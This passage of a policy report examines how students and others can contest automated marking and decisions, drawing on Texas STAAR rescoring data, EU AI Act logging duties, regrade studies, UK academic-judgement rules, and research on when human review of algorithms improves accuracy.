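Among the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 with some access and in 1 of the 11 without it. Success meant a favourable judgment or order, a regulator's finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000. All six failures with full access were claims against online platforms, which a US law protects from liability for what users post. In the one success without access, California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

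Stewart rightly does not claim that access caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and challengers may drop a case if the evidence reveals nothing wrong. Defendants often settle when the evidence looks damaging. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Stewart's definitions also make a link between access and success more likely, because borderline cases were recorded as partial access if the challenger could make a specific, testable claim, which is easier for people with stronger cases.

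Stewart also coded every case alone. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access 94% of the time, but this shows only that one person was consistent. The paper's list of cases contains 13 failures without access, not 10. The text describes three of these as failing despite access. Another three failed because ride-hailing drivers had to go to private arbitration, so a lack of evidence may not have been the reason.

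The survey lists the Dutch scandal as a success with full access, although parents spent years without success or full access. It omits Houston, which would not fit the pattern well because the teachers' strongest argument was that they could not check their scores. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much better a student would do with the records. The argument for keeping records does not depend on the survey, because people can rarely show an error in something they cannot see.

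### Five ways a challenge can fail

Records do not guarantee a fair hearing. Stewart distinguishes five points at which a challenge can break down:

- Opacity: the person does not know why the decision went against them, like the Dutch parents.
- Explanation without evidence: the person gets a reason but cannot check it, like the Houston teachers.
- Evidence without a forum: the person can show the error but has nowhere to take it. A family in Lowell with a badly scored grade 5 essay had no formal right of appeal.
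- A forum without standards: an appeal exists, but nobody has said what would make it succeed, as when a misconduct panel invites a student to prove authorship without saying what proof it would accept.
- Standards without remedies: the person proves the error and nothing changes. Houston's reluctance to recalculate a score comes close to this.

Stewart identified lack of evidence as the main obstacle in about three-quarters of the 168 cases. That share partly reflects who goes to court, because someone who never learns that a score exists is unlikely to sue over it. Better records help most with the first two failures and do little about the other three.

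### Testing a system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves, to help those who have an explanation but no evidence. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their case. The system would return a score for each, without revealing how it works. The institution would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour the person.

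Suppose a student gets 58 for an essay, two marks below the next class. The student changes the spelling from American to British, which should not matter under the criteria, and the mark rises to 61. Under Stewart's proposal, crossing the boundary would be grounds for an appeal, and the university would have to justify the difference. It would not automatically have to raise the mark, because the 61 could be the wrong mark.

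Random variation makes such tests harder to interpret. If a model gives an unchanged essay a different mark 16% of the time, a student who tries ten harmless changes has about an 83% chance of seeing at least one different mark by chance (1 − 0.84¹⁰). The student would first need to run the original essay several times to see how much its mark varies. Stewart sets the thresholds for scores and rankings above the expected noise, but the estimate of that noise comes from informal testing.

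The proposal deals well with trade secrets, because the person sees only the system's responses. It would have helped less in Houston, where a teacher's score also depended on the results of students elsewhere. A teacher could have tested how correcting one student's result would affect the score, but could not have checked whether SAS had used the right data for everyone else.

Gaming is a more serious problem in education than Stewart acknowledges. Fifty queries may be too few for one student to map a complicated system, but 1,000 students would have 50,000 between them, and they could share what they learned with the next year's students, who might face the same marking engine. Stewart suggests looking for coordinated queries and, for fraud-detection systems, giving access only to licensed representatives. Restricting access in this way would also suit AI-text detectors. The paper's main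 text puts education among the areas with limited or representative-led access, but an appendix lists it as suitable for direct access. Institutions could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping the records than to the tests. Essays can contain personal stories, and proctoring recordings show students in their bedrooms. Data protection law bars institutions from keeping such material longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise is to keep all records until the appeal deadline, then delete those for unchallenged results and keep the rest until the disputes end. If a check requires other students' data, an independent expert could examine the data without showing it to the challenger.

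Stewart estimates that testing would add less than 10% to the cost of running a system. The estimate relies on comparisons with other rights, including the right to dispute a US credit report, where there are about 4% as many disputes each year as consumers. At that rate, an exam body issuing 10,000 marks would get 400 requests. It could instead have a person mark those 400 essays from scratch, which at 12 minutes each would take 80 hours. For essay marks, this may be the better use of the money, because the student gets an independent judgement and the exam body does not have to interpret small changes in a score. Testing is more useful when rereading the work does little to resolve the dispute, as with AI-text detectors, or when the fault may affect a whole group.

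Keeping old versions could also be harder than Stewart expects. A company that owns its model can store each version fairly easily, but a university that rents one over the internet may lose access to a version when the developer retires it. In that case, the university should at least have the original output, the exact instructions and the name of the version.

### What the EU AI Act's logs would preserve

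Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically while they run. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and institutions to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties will cover automated marking and exam proctoring once the postponed rules apply.

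The Act does not list what a marking system's log must contain, though it does for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A supplier of marking software could perhaps comply with a log showing only that version 4.2 processed script 1178 at 10:02 and returned a 58. That log would show which version produced the mark, but not the instructions to the model, the comments on the reviewer's screen or the reviewer's reasons.

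Six months is also short for a dispute. Orion Newby waited about 14 months for a court to annul the finding against him, and the Uber drivers waited longer. Stewart proposes keeping logs for three years. Under Article 18, suppliers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but those documents describe how the system works in general and cannot show what happened to one student's essay.

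The logging articles do not give students a right to see the logs either. A student could ask for them under the GDPR, since an AI's comments on a script are probably personal data, just as an examiner's are, but the institution can provide only what it has kept.

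## What happens when students and schools contest a result?

A student who thinks a mark is wrong will usually ask for a re-mark before asking for a log. In Texas, schools can have a human rescore written answers on the state's reading tests, which are part of the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Menchaca reports that the state received 2,758 rescoring requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026.

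### How Texas scores a written answer

Texas redesigned STAAR to include fewer multiple-choice questions and more written ones, and began using its scoring engine in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) and the Texas Education Agency's report on spring 2024 describe the process:

1. Human scorers mark answers from field tests, which try out new questions. The engine learns to predict their scores from features of the writing, such as grammar, spelling and sentence variety, and from features linked to its meaning.
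2. During the real test, the engine scores every answer.
3. Humans score a random 10% or so of the answers without seeing the engine's scores. The contractor, Cambium Assessment, retrains the engine on some of these, and the new version scores everything again.
4. Humans also score answers that look unusual, and those on which either version of the engine has low confidence. These are often on the border between two scores.

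A human's score always replaces the engine's. In spring 2024, humans supplied 28.2% of about 9.7 million final scores and the engine supplied the rest.

The engine automatically gives a zero, without human review, to blank answers, refusals such as "I don't know", essays of eight words or fewer, and essays that mostly copy the passage or the question. These made up about 10% of essays in spring 2024, or more than 300,000. According to the agency's 2023 description, answers given codes for problems like these go to trained human scorers, but in spring 2024 only those with three of the nine codes did. Most of the automatic zeros are probably right, but the random check excludes them, so it cannot show how many are wrong.

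When humans score an essay, two readers each give up to three points for ideas and two for conventions such as spelling. The state adds these for a total out of ten. The engine imitates this with two models, each trained on one reader's scores.

The state requires the engine to agree with human scorers about as often as human scorers agree with each other. On short answers in the random sample, the engine gave the same score as the human 87.1% of the time, while two humans agreed 84.8% of the time. On low-confidence short answers, the engine matched the human 72.5% of the time, while two humans agreed 78.9% of the time. Scorers agree less often on essays. The engine's score for ideas, out of six, matched the human score on about 54% of essays. Two humans, using a simpler scale of zero to three, agreed on 60–69%, depending on the grade.

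### Why 13,300 corrections do not give an error rate

Rescoring raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, or about one for every five requests. The engine had given 58% of those scores and humans the other 42%. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), which reproduces Menchaca's article, adds that under 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests changed. (If each of 3.2 million students wrote three answers, as in 2024, the share would be about 0.14%.) Neither 21%, the number of raised scores divided by the number of requests, nor the figure below 0.5% is the engine's error rate.

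The 21% applies only to answers that schools chose because they doubted the score or because a few more points would matter. In 2025, when there were a third as many requests, about 28% had led to a change by late July. Schools may have sent the most promising answers first, in which case the rate would fall as they sent more. The 0.5% has the opposite fault, because calculating it this way assumes that every unchallenged score was correct.

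If the engine gave about 72% of the scores in 2026, as it did in 2024, human scores were nearly twice as likely as the engine's to go up after a request. This may not mean the engine is more accurate, because it passes borderline answers to humans, and a second reader is more likely to disagree about those. Schools may also have challenged human and engine scores at different rates.

Human rescorers vary too, and this variation raises scores overall because the state's rules allow a review to raise a score but not lower it. Suppose a human rescores 1,000 randomly chosen essays and is as likely to be more generous than the engine as to be harsher. Based on the 2024 sample, the two would give the same score for ideas on about 540 essays. About 230 others would go up, and about 230 would keep their original scores even though the rescorer scored them lower.

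That would be a success rate of 23% without any selection by schools, slightly higher than the actual rate in 2026. The comparison is rough because the actual requests also covered short answers, on which scorers agree more often. But it means the overall success rate is poor evidence that the engine is worse than a person, and mainly shows that essay scores are imprecise.

Random disagreement is a weaker explanation for the third-grade results, because it would raise at most half of the scores on randomly chosen essays. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that Texas schools sent for rescoring in 2025. In Dallas, scores rose on 85% of roughly 450 tests, and in nearly 40% of cases the gain was at least four points out of ten.

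Some of these jumps may come from the scale, which can turn a small disagreement about an essay's ideas into a six-point change. An essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions, so its total is zero even if the spelling is perfect. If both readers instead give it one point for ideas and full marks for conventions, its total is six. But the scale does not explain why so many scores went up. Either the original scoring was too harsh on third-grade essays, or schools were very good at finding scores that another reader would think too low. The figures do not show how many of these tests the engine had scored. Some third-graders whose schools made no requests probably had similar scores and kept them.

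### The state's defence

The Texas Education Agency attributes the corrections mainly to variation between scorers. In Alpine, a small district in West Texas, scores rose on about 37% of 79 rescored tests. An agency official told Alpine's superintendent, Michelle Rinehart, that such discrepancies occur with both human and machine scores and reflect the difficulty of judging writing. The official added that districts usually submit only tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of changing.

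A group of districts sued the state in 2024, partly over the engine, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. That is a fair point about any single essay, but it is less convincing for the third-grade results, where the second reader disagreed in the same direction most of the time.

Districts had also complained that a large number of essays received zeros. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests and testified for the state, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The agency has also pointed out that many students in the first round of computer scoring were retaking the exam.

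The agency also argues that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost an extra $15–20 million a year and delay the results. It stresses that the engine is not generative AI and does not learn from one answer to the next, although Cambium does retrain it during the scoring period.

Rinehart accepted that scorers vary, but objected that the state's A–F school ratings treat the scores as exact. The agency can't easily answer this objection, because if normal variation explains thousands of corrections, a single score is a weak basis for failing a student or downgrading a school.

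### Who asks, and who pays

Parents who doubt a score must go through their school district, whose testing staff submit the request. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* says the district must supply a purchase order number and pays $50 if the score does not improve. If districts paid this for every unsuccessful request in 2026, they spent about $2.6 million, or about $190 for each score that went up.

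A student's chance of a second reading therefore depends on the district's willingness to pay. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, about a quarter of the state's total. At the district's Thomas Jefferson High School, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students moved from failing their English exam to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. At $50 for each of the 37 tests whose scores did not rise, this would have cost the district $1,850. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves.

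Districts also have a reason to request rescoring, because STAAR results affect their schools' ratings. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that Arlington paid more than $170,000 for humans to re-mark 4,300 tests. Six schools' letter grades improved, and the district's overall rating rose from 76 to 77. The state's education commissioner acknowledged errors in how the agency had processed some scores, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that a problem at the agency had kept Arlington's rescored results out of the ratings. These errors do not necessarily mean that the engine had scored the essays incorrectly.

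Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth in requests to greater awareness from media coverage and conversations among superintendents. The Texas Education Agency's *Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* announced that schools and districts could download written answers in bulk from spring 2026, which probably made doubtful scores easier to find. Requests could therefore triple without any change in the engine's accuracy. The starting figure is uncertain too. Dallas alone reported sending more than 4,600 answers for review in 2024, while the state's figure was 2,758, so the two figures must measure different things.

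### Corrections that nobody requested

Since December 2025, Texas has rescored essays without waiting for a request when the student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency chose to start early, according to its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The law also replaces STAAR with a new test in 2027–28, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It is unclear whether the 2026 rescoring figures include the automatic rescores.

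Automatic rescoring helps students whose districts would not have paid for it. But it selects essays from students just below the next level, and being close to the boundary is a poor guide to whether a score is wrong. A student who got a zero for an essay that deserved a six could easily be several points below the next level, so the essay would not be rescored. If rescoring can only raise scores, it will also lift some students over the boundary by chance, while nobody rechecks the students just above it.

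A separate review in 2026 helped about twice as many students as the requests did. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts rescored answers consisting of a number, word or phrase, none of which the engine had scored. This was an annual check, so the corrections did not depend on a school noticing a problem or risking $50.

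About 1,400 faulty essay scores in Massachusetts in 2025 were discovered because a teacher in Lowell read some of the essays. If nobody in the schools had read them, most of the wrong scores would probably have stood. Even if every one had been six points too low, like the worst of the three faulty scores in Lowell, the average across all 750,000 essays would have fallen by only about 0.01 points, too little to notice in the statewide results.

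The discovery in Lowell helped students across Massachusetts because the contractor looked for the cause and found the other essays it had affected. In Texas, someone who requests rescoring is asking only for a new score for one student.

### Regrade requests in four politics courses

Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, used regrade requests to compare AI grading with human grading. In four university courses in 2023/24, they randomly chose about ten answers to each short question for the instructor to grade. GPT-4 graded the rest, using those graded answers as examples. Students could ask for a human to regrade any answer.

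The 271 students contested 1.41% of the 3,080 graded answers, or about 43. The rate was 0.93 percentage points higher for answers graded by humans than for those graded by GPT-4. But humans had graded only 12% of the answers, so the comparison includes only about eight contested human grades. The paper reports a standard error of 0.16 points for the difference, whereas a simple calculation from these counts gives about 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

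Only one request had much effect. In that case, somebody had made a mistake when copying GPT-4's output to the course website, and neither GPT-4's judgement nor an instructor's was at fault.

No student asked for a regrade because a mark was too high. Such a student would have had nothing to gain and marks to lose, and many students may not notice a generous mark in the first place. Regrade requests therefore measure only the errors that hurt students, which makes a generous marker look accurate. Suppose two markers each get 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and half of the students with marks that are too low ask for a regrade:

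| | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks too low | 50 | 10 |
| Marks too high | 50 | 90 |
| Regrade requests | 25 | 5 |

Marker B makes the same number of errors but receives a fifth as many requests. The AI in AlGhamdi's graphics exam gave marks that were too high on average, so it would probably have done well on this measure.

The number of requests also depends on the rules. In the politics courses, a regrade could lower the mark, which probably discouraged students with weak cases. In Texas, a request cannot lower the score. England's 2020 rules did not let students themselves appeal against their calculated grades. Local habits matter too, and Heinrich and colleagues suggest that students at their university rarely contest grades. Counting complaints is therefore a poor way to compare the quality of marking in two places.

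### Academic judgement in the UK

A university student in England or Wales who disagrees with a mark cannot get a second opinion on it from the student complaints body, the OIA. The Higher Education Act 2004 prevents the OIA from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement, and the courts have also been reluctant to decide what mark a student deserves. The OIA can still examine the facts of a case and whether the process was fair, as it has done in misconduct cases involving AI-text detectors.

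Wonkhe argues that AI marking could weaken the protection that this rule gives universities. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. A decision does not qualify just because an academic made it. The rule therefore depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. Students cannot challenge that view, but they can claim that no expert formed one. Whether a lecturer judged an essay or only approved a machine's mark is a question of fact, so the OIA could look into it.

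A case the OIA published in July 2025 suggests how it might do so. An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. According to Wonkhe, the OIA accepted that the marker's description of the marking could reasonably count for more than a detector's result. The student's evidence had the same weakness as a university's evidence when it accuses a student based on a detector's score.

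The MBA case does not settle what would happen if a university openly used AI for marking. The marker could not answer a complaint by denying that AI was involved, and would have to explain what they did after seeing the software's mark. Wonkhe expects this to be a weaker defence because the software's mark can anchor the marker's, and because a marker who saves time by not redoing the thinking is no longer giving their own judgement.

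The argument is plausible for marks that a lecturer approved without reading the work, but it does not apply to every use of AI in marking. A lecturer who reads an essay and agrees with the software has formed a view, even if the suggested mark influenced it. A student would also find it hard to show that a lecturer had not read the work, since the university holds any records of what the lecturer did. Even if the student showed this, the OIA still could not judge the essay itself or raise the mark. It could probably only recommend that the university have a person mark the essay.

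## When does human review improve decisions, and how can that be tested?

Human review of an essay's mark helps only if the reviewer is likely to mark the essay better than the software did. Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them, and researchers in several fields have found that people sometimes make good automated advice worse.

### Can a human check do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can leave the public worse off. He argues that oversight does not reliably protect people from an algorithm's mistakes, but requiring it makes people less worried about the algorithm, so an agency can adopt a flawed system and avoid accountability for the results. If Green is right, a poor marking engine with a nominal reviewer may be worse than the same engine alone, because without the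 reviewer the exam body would have to defend the engine.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, similarly warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors. One of its examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The system's providers relied on doctors to notice the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system.

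People can also use an algorithm to justify what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings invoked risk scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. This makes the judge look objective and the score look supervised. Ofqual's assurance in August 2020 that every grade drew on teachers' judgements may similarly have made the grades look supervised, even though most of the grades teachers submitted did not count.

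The second step in Green's argument depends on the first, because Green accepts that oversight might be a reasonable compromise between an algorithm's benefits and its risks if any of the proposed forms of oversight worked. The dispute is therefore largely about whether reviewers improve results, which researchers and institutions can measure.

### Two meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. It reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results spread. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

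The same researchers published a second analysis in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*), using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The new analysis covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first, but its results are similar.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
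| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The right comparison depends on what the institution would do otherwise. A school that marks everything by hand should compare the human-AI combination with people alone. An exam body deciding whether to add a reviewer to its engine should compare the combination with the engine alone, but most experiments don't include that comparison. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

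In the 2024 analysis, the outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
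| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. With the hotel reviews, people were little better than chance, so they could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

For marking, this suggests that review helps most where the software is weakest. The instructor in AlGhamdi's graphics exam would probably have improved the software's marks for drawings, but could have done little for multiple-choice answers, where the instructor and the software almost always agreed. A reviewer's skill on the answers they check matters more than their average skill across the exam.

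The experiments also differ from marking. They measured average performance, so a combination of person and algorithm could score worse overall and still prevent the most serious mistakes. If a reviewer corrects ten marks that are six points too low and changes 20 correct marks by one point each, the number of wrong marks doubles, but the total error falls from 60 points to 20. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision, as a reviewer does, but the researchers note that laboratory set-ups may not resemble real workplaces.

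The two analyses reached different results on how to organise the work. The first found no significant benefit from giving people and AI separate parts of a task, but only three experiments had planned the division in advance. In the second, dividing the work was associated with better results. Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis, but in the second they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings from the second analysis exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. They themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so individual numbers may also contain errors.

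Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) reach a similar preference through theory in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. They classify arrangements by how much a person's input can change the result. A driver who can only accept or refuse the one route a navigation system proposes is doing what they call "trivial monitoring". A driver who picks from several routes takes a single action at the end, and one who plans the journey step by step with the system is fully involved. They argue that full involvement has the most potential for safety but makes it harder to assign responsibility for the outcome. An examiner who can only approve a mark or send it back is doing something close to trivial monitoring.

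### Judges who overruled a risk score

The meta-analyses compare averages, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied overrides directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examines judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The data came from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended whether to release them, and the judge could override the recommendation.

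Such decisions are hard to evaluate because researchers can see whether released defendants broke the rules, but not whether detained defendants would have. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with this gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

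The judges had the authority to overrule the algorithm and could see other reports besides the score, but this was not enough for most of them to improve on the algorithm's predictions. Their discretion may still have had value, because the algorithm predicted only misconduct before trial, while a judge might also care about a defendant's job or children. An override that looks like a prediction error could have been deliberate mercy. It is harder to justify a marker's override this way, because the marking criteria are supposed to determine what counts towards the mark.

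An institution might respond by letting only its best reviewers overrule the software, but short records are a misleading way to identify them. Suppose 50 reviewers each make 20 overrides, and every override has an even chance of being right. About three of the reviewers will get at least 14 right by luck alone and look skilled. The institution should test those three again before giving them more power.

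Recommendations can also change decisions without giving anyone new information. Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations affected judges even when the predictions behind them stayed the same. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges by letting them share the blame for a mistake.

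### Human markers disagree with each other

Essay marks are also difficult to review because the human mark is itself uncertain. Two human readers in Texas agreed on an essay's score for ideas only 60–69% of the time, and AlGhamdi's recheck corrected more human marks than machine ones.

If the software's mark and the reviewer's mark are both inexact, replacing one with the other may change the student's result without making it more accurate. Suppose the fair mark for an essay is the average that a large panel of examiners would give, and the software and a single reviewer each typically miss it by four marks, with unrelated errors. If the reviewer's mark replaces the software's, the typical error is still four marks. Averaging the two marks reduces it to about 2.8 (4 ÷ √2), because some of the errors cancel out.

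That benefit shrinks if the reviewer has seen the software's mark first, because anchoring makes the two marks err in the same direction. Parallel marking avoids this. An institution can measure how much examiners disagree by occasionally giving the same script to two of them.

### What a reviewer can add

Software often lacks facts that a person can find out. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance published for consultation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives several examples. Software flags a warehouse worker for arriving late, but the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Another system treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud, when someone has misplaced a comma. In a third case, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected.

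The laboratory evidence has little bearing on such cases. In a task such as classifying birds, people and software are given the same picture, so people can contribute skill but no additional facts. Workers on the Allegheny child welfare hotline could look up the original records, and they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. But extra information isn't always enough. In the bail study, most judges had other reports and still used their discretion badly. An additional fact is most useful when it plainly contradicts the output, as the dentist's appointment does. A general impression of a defendant or a student is a much weaker reason to overrule the output.

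Another reply is that people have an interest in a hearing even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. A student accused of cheating may want to put their case to someone who can understand it, answer their arguments and change the result. The Dutch draft connects human intervention with dignity, and says that people attend to individual circumstances while algorithms reflect general patterns. An institution could reasonably accept a slightly higher error rate in order to give people such a hearing.

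This argument supports appeals and hearings much more than routine sign-off, because a reviewer who approves 300 marks in an afternoon does not hear from any of the students. If the purpose is to let students be heard, the institution should use the reviewer's time for those who object, and make sure all students know they can object.

Some people also value human review because it makes someone responsible for the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible a reviewer feels when an AI limits the available choices. They showed 274 people videos from a simulated delivery drone and gave them seven seconds to choose an action in each of ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available. People with one available action prevented more crashes than the other participants, and felt less responsible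 when the drone crashed.

The study's design partly produced the gain in safety, because the AI always left the right action available for the first nine emergencies. With a faulty AI, the one-action group would have had a wrong action or none. The more useful finding for designing a review is that people with two actions felt as responsible as people with six, but were no more accurate. A reviewer who feels responsible for a mark is therefore not necessarily more likely to get it right. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this feeling of responsibility by adding pointless choices.

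### Two reviewers with the same override rate

An institution needs to know how many wrong results its reviewers correct and how many correct results they make wrong to find out whether they help. The override rate combines the two. Suppose an engine gives 10,000 marks, 200 of them wrong. One reviewer corrects 90% of the wrong marks and wrongly changes 1% of the correct ones. Another corrects no errors and wrongly changes 2.84% of the correct marks. Both reviewers change about 278 marks, so their override rates are the same.

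| | Careful reviewer | Useless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks corrected | 180 | 0 |
| Correct marks changed to wrong ones | 98 | 278 |
| Total overrides | 278 | 278 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Wrong marks after review | 118 | 478 |

The careful reviewer removes about two-fifths of the errors, and the useless one more than doubles them. A manager who sees only the override rate could not tell them apart. (The example assumes that an override of a wrong mark always produces the right one.)

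Even the careful reviewer can make things worse if the software improves. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*wrong results corrected > correct results spoiled*

With 200 wrong marks, a reviewer who catches 90% of them can wrongly change up to 180 of the 9,800 correct marks, or 1.84%, without increasing the total number of errors. If a new version of the engine makes only 50 errors, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, would correct 45 of them but wrongly change about 100 correct marks. Review would then raise the number of wrong marks from 50 to about 105.

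Real override rates are just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have trusted the system too much, or it may usually have been right. An overall rate can also hide differences between groups of cases, as it would for the recruiters the ICO studied, who neglected low scores. An institution should at least calculate the rate separately for high and low scores.

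### Planting errors

A more direct test is to put known errors into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that occasionally inserts a realistic picture of a weapon or another threat into the X-ray image while staff screen luggage. The screener then learns whether they spotted it. According to the EDPS, the unpredictable timing helps keep people alert, which is otherwise difficult when real threats are rare.

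An exam body could do the same with marks:

1. Take scripts from an earlier year on which several examiners have agreed a mark.
2. Give some of them a wrong machine mark and leave the others correct.
3. Mix them into the reviewers' queues.
4. Count how many wrong marks the reviewers correct and how many correct ones they change.
5. Remove the test scripts before releasing any results.

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 60%, but a different 50 errors might have given a different rate, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. With so few errors, the exam body cannot tell whether its reviewers catch a little under half of such errors or nearly three-quarters. If they caught 120 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

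The types of error matter at least as much as the number. Of the 50 planted errors, 20 might be absurd, such as a zero for a good essay, and 30 might be good essays marked seven points too low. Reviewers who caught all 20 absurd marks and ten of the others would also score 60%, despite missing two-thirds of the less obvious errors. An exam body should plant the kinds of errors its software makes, which it can identify by comparing machine marks with independent human ones.

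Measuring how often reviewers change correct marks to wrong ones takes a larger sample. If reviewers change none of 50 correct marks, their true rate of wrong changes could still be nearly 6%. In the 10,000-mark example, any rate above 1.84% would cancel out the benefit of review. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower than that, the exam body would need to find no wrong changes in about 160 correctly marked scripts.

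A test can also overestimate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. If one script in ten contains a planted error but the engine makes an error in only one in 50, reviewers have far more reason to stay alert during the test. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also take more care. Planting errors rarely and throughout the marking period reduces both problems, but collecting enough results then takes longer.

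The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends repeatedly testing reviewers with planted errors, a method it calls "mystery shopping". It also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. An exam body could lower that risk by telling reviewers in advance that it plants errors and by using the results to improve training and workloads. If it disciplines reviewers for a few missed errors, they may start changing correct marks to be safe.

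### Marking a sample again without seeing the first mark

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes the institution has thought of. To find other mistakes, the institution can ask experienced examiners to mark a random sample of real scripts without seeing the machine's mark or the reviewer's. Comparing all three marks shows whether the review moved results closer to the examiners' independent judgement.

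A simple random sample is inefficient if errors are rare. A sample of 400 from the 10,000 marks would contain about eight of the engine's errors, and about five wrong marks would remain in the sample after the careful reviewer's work. The difference could easily be chance. Sampling the overridden and accepted marks separately works much better:

| Blind check | Careful reviewer | Useless reviewer |
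|---|---|---|
| 50 overrides: how many corrected an error? | About 32 | 0 |
| 500 accepted marks: how many are wrong? | About 1 | About 10 |

Checking fifty scripts is enough to show that the useless reviewer's overrides do harm. Checking the marks that the reviewer accepted takes longer, but it is the only way to find the errors the reviewer missed.

Blind examiners also make mistakes. If an examiner wrongly rejects 1% of correct marks, a check of 500 accepted marks will produce about five false alarms. A careful reviewer who missed one error would then appear to have missed six. A second blind examiner should therefore mark any script on which the first disagrees with the result, without knowing why they received it. The institution should also decide before the check begins how large a difference counts as an error.

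Blind re-marking works poorly for AI-text detectors, because a second expert who reads the essay usually can't tell who wrote it either. A university could instead test its reviewers with essays whose origin it knows, such as some written by volunteers under supervision and some by an AI. The test would have to include the drafts and other evidence that a real panel sees.

### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

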